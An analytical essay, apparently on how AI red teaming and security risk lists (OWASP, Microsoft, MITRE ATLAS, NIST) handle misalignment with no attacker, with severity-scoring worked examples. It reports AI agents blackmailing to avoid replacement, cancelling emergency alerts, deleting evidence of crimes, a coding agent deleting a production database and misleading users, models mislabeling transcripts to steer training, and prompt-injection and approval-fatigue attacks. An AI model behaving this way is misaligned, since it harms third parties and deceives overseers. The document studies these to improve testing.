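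By August 2026, an AI agent had invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. This was the most serious case from the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, quoted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026). The project and its maintainer were real, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A security team would immediately recognise the technique as social engineering, but would have more trouble deciding whom to record as the actor.

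Some people think that the two kinds of testing should stay separate. Sinha and colleagues contrast their own position with the view that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and so needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) supports part of this view. It says that adversarial prompting and traditional security testing need different expertise and environments, and that neither can replace the other because they assess different things.

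Sinha and colleagues answer that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together. This is a good reason to test the assistant and its mail server as one system, but a weaker reason to organise all testing around attackers, since parts can also be unsafe together without an attacker. For example, the false report about the invitations requires only a model that overstates its success and a server that rejects half the mail.

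### Looking for failure without an enemy

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, but they would have teams start by asking what a system's makers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real use. They think red teaming should be a collaboration, not a contest to collect as many clever break-ins as possible.

They divide red teaming into two levels. Model red teaming looks for the model's limits and unexpected abilities. System red teaming follows the whole product through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team might ask whether the product needs AI at all and what it must never do. During design, the team would examine how the system handles errors and expresses uncertainty to users. During maintenance, it would look for gradual changes in behaviour that ordinary technical monitoring misses.

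A team that examined the email assistant's error handling would have a good chance of finding the false report about the invitations, without having to call it deception or decide who the attacker was. But the team would have to join the project long before the two-week test just before launch, and Majumdar and colleagues object to waiting until that test to start.

Majumdar and colleagues are especially concerned with emergent risks, which arise from interactions and may not show up when testers examine each part alone. For example, several agents that work well individually might coordinate in ways nobody planned. They also want teams to consider a product's long-term social effects, such as changes in how users behave or in what work remains for people to do. A red team could hardly observe these effects in a laboratory, and Microsoft's form has no obvious place for them because it begins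 with a particular actor doing something to a particular system.

Even so, they bring the attacker back in their advice on threat models for emergent risks, where they ask teams to show how adversaries might exploit behaviour that arises from interactions between agents. They say much less there about behaviour that is harmful without anyone exploiting it, although elsewhere they recommend monitoring for behavioural drift. They are also proposing a programme rather than reporting results. They acknowledge that security methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, and that tools for tracing failures across a whole system still have to be built.

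### The model as an insider

An insider threat is someone who misuses their legitimate access to an organisation. Firewalls and passwords do little to stop them, so companies limit what each employee can reach and watch for unusual behaviour. The idea also suits AI agents, which work inside a company and hold real credentials. Majumdar and colleagues noted in 2025 that most AI experts failed to consider insider risks. By August 2026 the comparison had reached the trade press for security managers, where Schuett (2026) argued in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that traditional controls are not enough for autonomous software.

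Anthropic had already based an experiment on this comparison in June 2025. Rivasseau (2026) points out in *I must delete the evidence* that the subtitle of Anthropic's paper described language models as possible insider threats, and that the theme runs through the whole paper. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read internal emails and act on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. It could accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. Nobody had attacked the model or asked it to blackmail anyone.

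*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. iAfrica reported 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal.

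The experiment is good evidence that a security concept can lead to tests for misalignment. The insider comparison led researchers to examine the model as a trusted actor with access, an incentive and an opportunity. The experiment is weaker evidence about what product-security teams do, because alignment researchers ran it. They borrowed an idea from security but were not trying to protect a product from its users.

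Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were also artificial. Its researchers had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options, such as raising the matter with someone. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". The Decoder added that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models, and that the 96% blackmail rate came from a text-only version of the test. That rate shows that the model can choose blackmail under pressure, but a company can't use it to estimate how often an agent in its own offices would do so.

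Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, mention the blackmail case in a wider criticism of research on scheming. They work at the AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, but they compare the field's methods to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes and read too much into their animals' signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every session, analysed the signs statistically and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. A scenario that threatens a model and gives it a compromising email might likewise prompt the behaviour it was meant to detect.

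Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of models' thoughts and intentions. In a blackmail test, a tester could add controls by running the same emails without the threat of replacement, and again without the affair. Avoiding talk of intentions is harder for anyone who compares the agent to a disloyal employee, because people who investigate such employees care a great deal about motive. A tester could record only what access the agent had and how it used that access. This would be enough to improve the company's safeguards, but not to predict what the agent would do in a different situation.

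### What later models did

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company believes that earlier models' blackmail came largely from pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, and that later alignment training did too little to discourage it. For the Claude 4 models, most of that alignment training was ordinary chat without tools, so it did not carry over well to agents that could send emails and take other actions.

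The repair took several attempts. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of resisting temptations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two similar scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Because this material looked very different from the test, the improvement was more likely to carry over to other situations.

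A low score on the original test could easily mislead a red team about such a repair. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test could sharply reduce blackmail without improving behaviour in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Security teams often check a repair by repeating the attack that exposed the flaw. That works for a bug in a video-processing program, but for a tendency such as blackmail, the team also needs to test scenarios that the model has not seen in training.

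The series of perfect scores begins with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score Anthropic itself had treated as unreliable. In the model's system card, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company declined to report full results for the blackmail test and its companion tests. The model's responses had often included remarks that the scenario looked like a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real crisis. The company also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

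In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models from six developers, using an AI auditor that ran each scenario 20 times per model. Besides the agent that sabotaged the training run, they found agents that helped a company founder conceal fraud and agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. Results differed widely between models, but Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking them, because they were searching for failures and had developed some scenarios by trying them on particular models. A model with a low failure rate may have been lucky in the choice of scenarios. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test.

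Red teams often use a language model to score the answers of the model they are testing. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and told them that an accurate label would help train such refusals away. Several Claude models mislabeled most of the transcripts, but far fewer when the researchers reversed the stated consequence, which suggests that the models were trying to influence the training. A red team that considers only human attackers has little reason to suspect its scoring model, even though an unreliable scorer could distort every result.

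### Loyal agents

An AI agent can do harm by being too loyal to its company, as well as by acting like a disloyal employee. Rivasseau objects that research on misaligned agents concentrates on risks to the companies that deploy them, and designed an experiment in which an agent's loyalty could harm someone else. The agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm and is instructed to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive. An employee discovers fraud and asks to meet the chief executive, then sends a message from the basement saying he is bleeding and needs help. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the man's messages.

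Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026 and classified the responses by hand. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of these they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. Twelve of the models did so at least once. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Like the blackmail test, this is a single contrived scenario, and its instructions push the agent hard towards deleting the evidence by reminding it to obey the chief executive and keep the firm profitable. The results show that many models would follow such instructions even when that means destroying evidence of a crime, but not how often agents in real use help to cover up crimes.

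An insider-threat test that looks only for harm to the company would rate these agents as trustworthy, since they did what the chief executive told them to do. Testers could record the case more easily on Microsoft's form, with the chief executive as a hostile user and the agent as his instrument. But the client and the testers agree on the threat model first, and a company that orders a red-team test to protect itself is unlikely to list its own chief executive as an attacker.

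## Published lists of AI risks and how entries get onto them

Many red teams take at least part of their threat model from a published list of AI risks, and other people use the same lists to judge the team's work. OWASP has no legal authority, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline. Companies cite them in procurement questionnaires, audit findings and internal engineering standards, according to Respan (2026), which sells red-teaming software. Respan's software labels each finding with OWASP and MITRE identifiers and gives the whole test a letter grade. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, Microsoft asks red teams to add its new categories of agent failure to their "coverage matrix", a table of the risks they test.

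A risk without a row in such a table is easy to forget. If a team ticks off all ten of OWASP's risks, the customer sees a full table and has little reason to ask about an eleventh. A tick can also mislead if the team had no way to test for that risk. Respan points out that testers who can only talk to an agent cannot examine its training data or supply chain, and advises teams to report such risks as untested. OWASP used the label LLM06 for excessive agency in 2025 but for unbounded consumption in 2026, so a contract that requires a test for LLM06 needs to specify the year.

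### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Hundreds of AI security experts contributed, and readers downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026).

| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
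| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | A system with too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy turns bad model output into damaging actions |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or other component from outside is unsafe or is not what its supplier claims |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or fine-tuning changes how the model behaves |
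| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone clone the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or tool descriptions that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search give the model the wrong material or leak data |
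| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Its classifiers could not sort 1,075 of them, about one in seven, because they had too little detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to affect the ranking. The vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

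Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, although it would have missed the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies fight prompt injection so hard that few clean successes reach a public database. Invicti, which sells security testing, treats this explanation as settled in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or if victims did not notice them. Incident rates at companies with weak defences would help distinguish these explanations.

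Misinformation, by contrast, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list, and rose only from ninth to seventh. The security company Mend.io argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, but the most expensive failures had no attacker. The gap is some evidence for the claim about practitioners, although they also ranked excessive agency highly, and that risk doesn't require an attacker. The gap doesn't support the claim about expense, because the ranking used the number of incidents, not their cost.

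In a simplified version of the formula, each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents, and its final score is 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents. A risk with no recorded incidents can still score up to 75, and with a vote score of 34 or more it would beat a risk that has the maximum incident score but no votes, which gets 25. Expert judgement can therefore keep a rare or hidden risk on the list. This is useful for loss of control, where waiting for incidents would be a bad way to set priorities. But if the experts aren't worried about a risk with no incidents, it will probably miss the list, since a vote score of 10 would give it a final score of only 7.5.

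The voters attack and defend AI systems for a living, so they may well know more about break-ins than about models that misreport their own work. If they rank deception low, incident data is unlikely to make up for it. Vulnerability databases mainly collect software flaws, and a user who believes the email assistant's false report about the forty invitations has no reason to report an incident.

The list does cover the false report, which fits OWASP's definition of misinformation. OWASP's advice to ground the model's output in authoritative sources and verify its claims before acting on them would also help. But the same category includes ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date in a summary, so a count of misinformation doesn't separate those mistakes from cases where a model receives twenty rejection notices and reports success anyway. A company needs that distinction to know whether it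 can trust an agent's account of its own work.

Excessive agency is the most useful entry against misalignment. It covers damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved, and the main remedy is to give each tool only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage from a scammer, a mistake or a model with aims of its own. The project's leaders give similar advice for the whole list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails.

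This approach gives testers less reason to measure propensities, since a team can check that an agent's permissions hold without knowing how often the agent would abuse them. Tighter permissions also wouldn't stop the false report about the invitations, because the assistant needs only permission to write to its own user. In a related objection, Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance because it is never quite the same twice. He would put the effort into noticing failures quickly and finding their causes. That would work better against deception than another approval step, provided someone checks the agent's reports against an independent record.

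None of the ten entries is about dangerous capabilities. If a model gives weapons advice after a jailbreak, a tester could record it under prompt injection, but the same advice given without a jailbreak has no obvious entry. The omission is reasonable for a list about application security, but customers who treat the list as a summary of AI risk could overlook it.

### Rogue agents

OWASP limits this list to models used as components of an application. In December 2025 it released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Its entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of users' trust, and rogue agents.

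Hundreds of contributors worked on the agent list, and a board of experts reviewed it. The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, cite individual cases rather than a large incident count. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, they give an example for six of the ten entries. For goal hijacking, the example is EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot send out company data without the user clicking on anything. Because a single good example can help establish an entry, new risks can get onto this list more easily than onto one based on frequency.

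Definitions of rogue agents vary. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation hosted by NIST, first describes them as "compromised or malicious agents" that deviate from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. It later defines a rogue agent as one that "becomes misaligned or compromised". The announcement of the list mentions "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course for developers, uses "malicious or compromised".

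The difference matters to a tester because "compromised or malicious" suggests an agent that an attacker has taken over or planted, while "misaligned" requires no attacker. OWASP's example supports the broader reading. As Sotiropoulos describes it, a Replit coding agent that nobody had attacked invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* gives another scenario without an attacker, in which an agent told to cut costs deletes the backups because that saves the most money. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* reads the entry as covering misalignment in general, including an agent that only pretends to comply.

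The entry therefore covers misalignment without an attacker, but a tester could easily miss this. In Snyk's main example, an agent that indexes company documents reads a planted page and gradually changes what it treats as relevant, until staff can no longer find the company's security advisories. Developers who learn from this example will probably start their tests by planting a page. The course also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update, with no outside attacker.

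Another OWASP entry, on exploitation of users' trust, has an example that closely resembles the forty invitations. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker poisons an assistant's memory, and the assistant then tells a finance worker that it has verified a supplier's payment. The worker approves the payment, which is fraudulent. If the assistant had made the same false claim without an attack, testers could put it under rogue agents, or under misinformation on OWASP's other list. Giving several testers the same transcript and comparing the headings they choose would be a simple way to measure the risk of misclassification.

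OWASP gives little advice on testing for rogue agents. Sotiropoulos recommends regular red teaming for "rogue agent behaviour", along with prompt injection, cascading failures, code execution and supply-chain tampering, but the recommendation doesn't cover how to set up a situation in which an agent might misbehave, or how many times to run it. Much of the other advice concerns agents already in use. This includes watching for changes in behaviour, logging everything, and treating anomalies as a company would treat an insider threat.

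Snyk adds more specific controls. Developers can write down which inputs and actions they expect from an agent and have other software block anything else. They can periodically check that the agent still works within those limits, and shut it down quickly if it does not. Snyk also proposes that staff regularly search for important documents to see whether the agent's index still returns them, which comes close to a test of propensity.

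Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks when describing such behaviour, and links it to an OpenAI paper on hallucinations, the false statements that models make confidently. On this view, the emphasis on always giving an answer makes the problem worse. If that also explains false reports of success, changing the training might help more than extra monitoring. In that case, calling the agent an insider threat would fit the company's defences better than it would explain the agent's behaviour.

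### Microsoft's list of agent failures

Microsoft's AI red team published its first list of agent failures, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. According to Microsoft, the team started with failures from its own tests, had groups across the company review them, and then interviewed outside developers. The team also drew on the company's rules for secure development and responsible AI. It therefore had several ways to include failures that no attacker had caused. The team kept its division between security and safety, but safety covered other harms to users or society as well as harmful content. The list also includes hallucinations and bias, which predate agents but matter more when a model can act.

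In June 2026 the team added seven categories, based on a year of tests on agents in real use. All but one of the definitions involve an adversary or something that an adversary has compromised:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a tampered component, such as a plugin, gives the agent instructions in ordinary language.
- **Goal hijacking:** "adversarial instructions" that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
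- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to the agent that hands out tasks.
- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** text or images on a screen carry instructions that people do not notice.
- **Session context contamination:** an adversary introduces data early in a session to bias what the agent does later.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** a malicious server exploits the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools.
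- **Capability and architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals how it works, sometimes simply because someone asks.

An innocent user could cause the disclosure in the last category, but Microsoft includes it mainly because the disclosed details help attackers. The definition of goal hijacking excludes an agent that drifts to a different goal without anyone's instructions, even though it would do the same thing as a hijacked agent. Similarly, an agent that exaggerates its permissions falls under trust escalation only if someone has compromised it.

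The additions reflect what the testers found. They succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They tired people out with repeated requests, exploited systems that did not ask for approval every time, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action after the agent was started. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way to gain access, and testers often used it to plant instructions in an agent's memory that could affect later sessions. Attacks that were spread over a whole session were hard to detect because no single step looked wrong. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details that the agent had revealed about itself.

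Some of these findings would also help against a misaligned agent. An agent could wear people down with approval requests, either on its own initiative or because its task produces many of them, and the human check would fail in the same way. Microsoft recommends writing approval requests from the underlying tool calls and not from the agent's description of what it is about to do. If the email assistant's makers applied the same rule to its reports, the user would see the server's count of delivered invitations. The rule works whether the false description comes from an attacker or from the model's own tendency.

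The way the list grew could still reinforce a focus on attackers. Testers pose as attackers and find attacks, which Microsoft turns into categories that it tells red teams to make mandatory. The outside evidence Microsoft cites has the same bias. It includes 99 vulnerabilities that researchers published in MCP software in 2025 and 512 that an audit found in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Such flaws are much easier to count than false status reports.

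This loop is only a possibility. The seven categories add to the 2025 list without replacing its safety failures, and Microsoft reports that the year's tests confirmed some of its earlier predictions and disproved others. Unprovoked deception may be missing from the additions because testers looked for it and rarely found it, or because they never looked. A count of the tests that gave the agent ordinary work with no attacker involved would help to settle this.

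### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, one of the catalogues from which Microsoft's red team takes the names of attacks, grew out of a project that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations began in 2020. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes the catalogue's tactics as an adversary's goals and its techniques as the actions taken to reach them. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 by November. MITRE (2026) reported that its Secure AI project had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE says it covers agents because systems that act with less human oversight create "new opportunities for adversaries" and new risks for organisations.

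Companies can contribute their own research to ATLAS. The security firm Zenity, for example, had compiled a matrix of attacks on AI agents and worked with MITRE to adapt them for the catalogue. The standard of evidence is not especially high. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique, in which "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Anthropic's blackmail experiment would meet that standard, but the format excludes it because nobody attacked the model, so the entry would have no adversary.

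Some ATLAS techniques could still describe what a misaligned agent does. In February 2026 ATLAS added "Escape to Host", the security term for breaking out of an isolated environment into the machine that runs it. An agent could do this on its own initiative, and a tester could use the name to record it, although the tester's record would have no adversary in it.

The security company Trend Micro pointed out this gap in 2024, arguing that accidental harm from a rogue AI often stems from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS attack technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. It preferred to record separately whether a person or an AI caused the harm, and whether the harm was accidental or intentional. OWASP has since added rogue agents to the risks it lists. AEGIS objected that in ATLAS "AI is the target, not the actor", and its *ATX-1* goes further by listing 29 techniques in which the agent is the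 source of the threat. AEGIS is a small project that found some of these techniques while testing its own software, so although its catalogue shows that security people can describe agents this way, it doesn't show that many do.

The 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning* sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For generative AI, the attacker's aims include misuse, such as getting past a model's restrictions to obtain harmful content. Unprovoked deception by a model doesn't fit this scheme. NIST's 2024 risk profile for generative AI, however, doesn't start from an attacker. Its twelve risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents confidently. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links its ten risks to this profile, ATLAS and seven other frameworks.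 A team that follows those links could find risks that the OWASP list leaves out, but only if it reads beyond the matching entries.

The same people help write several of these lists. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's 2025 list, sits on the review board for OWASP's agent list with another member of Microsoft's red team. The board also includes NIST's lead on adversarial AI and Zenity's chief technology officer. This overlap makes it easier to keep terms consistent. It also means that an omission shared by several lists may reflect one community's priorities rather than several independent judgements.

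The table compares how the lists treat attacks and the three other classes of risk. "Partly" means an entry covers some cases without separating them from ordinary errors or attacks.

| List | Attacks on a product | Dangerous capabilities | Deception without an attacker | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model applications (2026) | Most entries | No entry | Partly, under misinformation | Partly, under excessive agency |
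| OWASP, agents (2025) | Most entries | No separate entry, but rogue agents may copy themselves | Yes, under rogue agents | Partly, under rogue agents |
| Microsoft, agent failures (2025, with the 2026 additions) | Many of the 2025 entries and all seven additions | None of the additions | Partly, under hallucinations | Partly, under bypass of human approval |
| MITRE ATLAS | The whole catalogue | Outside its format | Only if an adversary causes it | Only if an adversary causes it |
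| NIST, attack catalogue (2025) | The whole catalogue | Only if an attacker gets past a model's restrictions | Only if an attacker causes it | Only if an attacker causes it |
| NIST, generative AI profile (2024) | Yes, under information security | Yes, including weapons | Partly, under confabulation | No entry |

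## Severity scores and bug bounties

A red team often finds more faults than the product's owners have time to repair, so security teams use severity scores to rank them. OWASP, which publishes the ranked lists of AI risks, also has a general method for scoring a single finding, the Risk Rating Methodology. OWASP recommends fixing the most severe risks first and accepting that some aren't worth fixing. For example, a control that costs $100,000 and prevents $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay for itself.

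Scores can also influence what testers look for next, because bug bounties usually pay more for severe flaws. As of July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty paid nothing for findings with the lowest priority. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google paid researchers a record $17.1 million in 2025 and has since changed its rewards to draw them towards complex flaws that AI tools have trouble finding. Google evidently expects rewards to affect what researchers look for, though the change doesn't show how many respond. A company's own red team isn't paid through bounties, but it would probably also lose interest in a kind of fault that always ranked lowest.

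### Two findings under OWASP's method

OWASP describes risk as likelihood times impact. In practice, the tester averages two sets of numbers and looks up the result in a grid.

Likelihood has eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four describe the attacker, which OWASP calls the "threat agent": the group's skill, its motive, the access or resources it needs, and its size. The other four are how easily the group could discover the flaw, how easily the group could exploit it, how well the group already knows about it, and how likely the company is to detect an exploit. A higher score always means a successful attack is more likely.

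OWASP divides impact into technical and business factors. The technical factors are loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. The business factors are financial damage, reputational damage, non-compliance and privacy violations. OWASP prefers the business factors if the tester has good information about the business.

Likelihood = sum of the eight likelihood factors ÷ 8

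Impact = sum of the four impact factors ÷ 4

An average below 3 is low, one from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and anything higher is high. The grid then gives the severity:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

Suppose a red team finds that the email assistant leaked the customer list by following the scammer's hidden instruction, and that it gave a false report about the forty invitations. The values below are illustrative, but all come from OWASP's list of options. The false report has no attacker, so the table shows three scores for it: one with the lowest available value for every factor that refers to an attacker, one with the user as the attacker, and one with the assistant as the attacker.

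| Factor | Leaked customer list | False report, no attacker | False report, user as attacker | False report, assistant as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Motive | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Size of group | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Detection | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
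| **Likelihood** | 7.6 (high) | 1.9 (low) | 4.0 (medium) | 6.8 (high) |
| **Business impact** | 5.0 (medium) | 1.8 (low) | 1.8 (low) | 1.8 (low) |
| **Severity** | High | Note | Low | Medium |

The leak is easy to score. Anyone on the internet can send the email, the reward is high, and prompt injection is public knowledge. For business impact, the tester might choose 3 for financial damage, 5 for reputation, 5 for non-compliance and 7 for the privacy of thousands of customers, for an average of 5.0.

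In the case of the false report, seven of the eight likelihood factors refer to a threat agent that doesn't exist. The user has no motive to be misinformed, and nobody knows whether the assistant has anything like a motive. Ease of exploit has no clear meaning, because the user triggers the fault with an ordinary request.

The skill score is even more misleading. The assistant gets a 9 because current models can hack, although writing a false sentence takes no hacking. The user gets a 1, although a fault that unskilled people trigger by accident will probably occur more often than one that takes an expert. Ordinary security flaws have the same problem. A commenter on OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk* argued that an exploit simple enough for a baby to run should get the highest value for skill. The dispute lasted so long that OWASP now refuses edits to that factor.

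The value for opportunity depends on how the tester reads OWASP's wording. An attack that requires full access gets a 0, presumably because few attackers have it. The assistant already has the mailbox access it needs, so its value in the table is 9. Changing that to 0 would lower the likelihood from 6.8 to 5.6 and the severity from Medium to Low. A tester could also leave out all seven factors that refer to an attacker. That would leave only detection, and its value of 8 would make the likelihood high.

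OWASP allows companies to add factors and change their weights, so a company could replace likelihood with a measured rate. On a scale from 0 to 9, an assistant that misreports half of its failures would get 4.5, and one that misreports one in fifty would get about 0.2. The red team would then have a reason to measure propensities, because it would need them to calculate the score. The scale would still need to be adjusted for how heavily the assistant is used, since one with thousands of failed tasks a day would produce dozens of false reports even at the lower rate.

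The impact score raises a different problem, because the tester saw the tendency in only one task. Twenty missing guests are a minor loss, but the same assistant might send out product recalls. OWASP advises testers to assume the worst case, which here could justify 7 for financial damage, 9 for reputation, 7 for non-compliance and the minimum of 3 for privacy. The average of 6.5 is high, and the three severities in the table become Medium, High and Critical.

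The same behaviour can therefore rank anywhere from the bottom of the list to the top. A thoughtful tester can rank the false report high, so this isn't strictly a blind spot. But a hurried tester who enters the minimum wherever a factor doesn't apply will file it as a Note.

### CVSS and the score for AI agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, is a more widely used standard that gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, manages it. Version 4 has eleven base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. Five concern the attack:

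- **Attack vector:** whether the attacker can work over the internet or needs to be on a nearby network, on the machine or physically present.
- **Attack complexity:** whether the attacker has to get around defences, for example.
- **Attack requirements:** whether the attack works only under particular conditions.
- **Privileges required:** none, low or high.
- **User interaction:** none, passive or active.

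The other six metrics record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in systems connected to it. Each can be high, low or none (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*). The calculator looks up a score for a group of similar combinations, based on experts' comparisons, and adjusts it for the particular case instead of averaging the values. Companies can refine the result with information about real attacks and their own systems. Until they do, the calculator uses worst-case values for both (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*). The security company Rapid7 (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and that companies should not use it alone to assess risk.

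The CVSS score of the false report depends mainly on whether a false statement to the user counts as a loss of integrity. If it doesn't, all six impact metrics are "none" and the score is 0. If it counts as a low loss of integrity, and an ordinary user can trigger it over the internet, the score is 5.3 (medium).

OWASP has a separate project for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The method starts with the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

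Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors are autonomy, control over tools, control through natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory across sessions, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. Each factor gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones, a minimum that OWASP calls provisional.

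Suppose the email assistant gets 1 each for autonomy, natural language and non-determinism, 0.5 each for tools, context, opacity and memory, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 5. With a CVSS score of 5.3, the default multiplier of 0.97 and weak defences, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.3. The final score is 7.6, in the High band. This seems to fix the problem, since the same fault would be only a Note under one reading of the older method.

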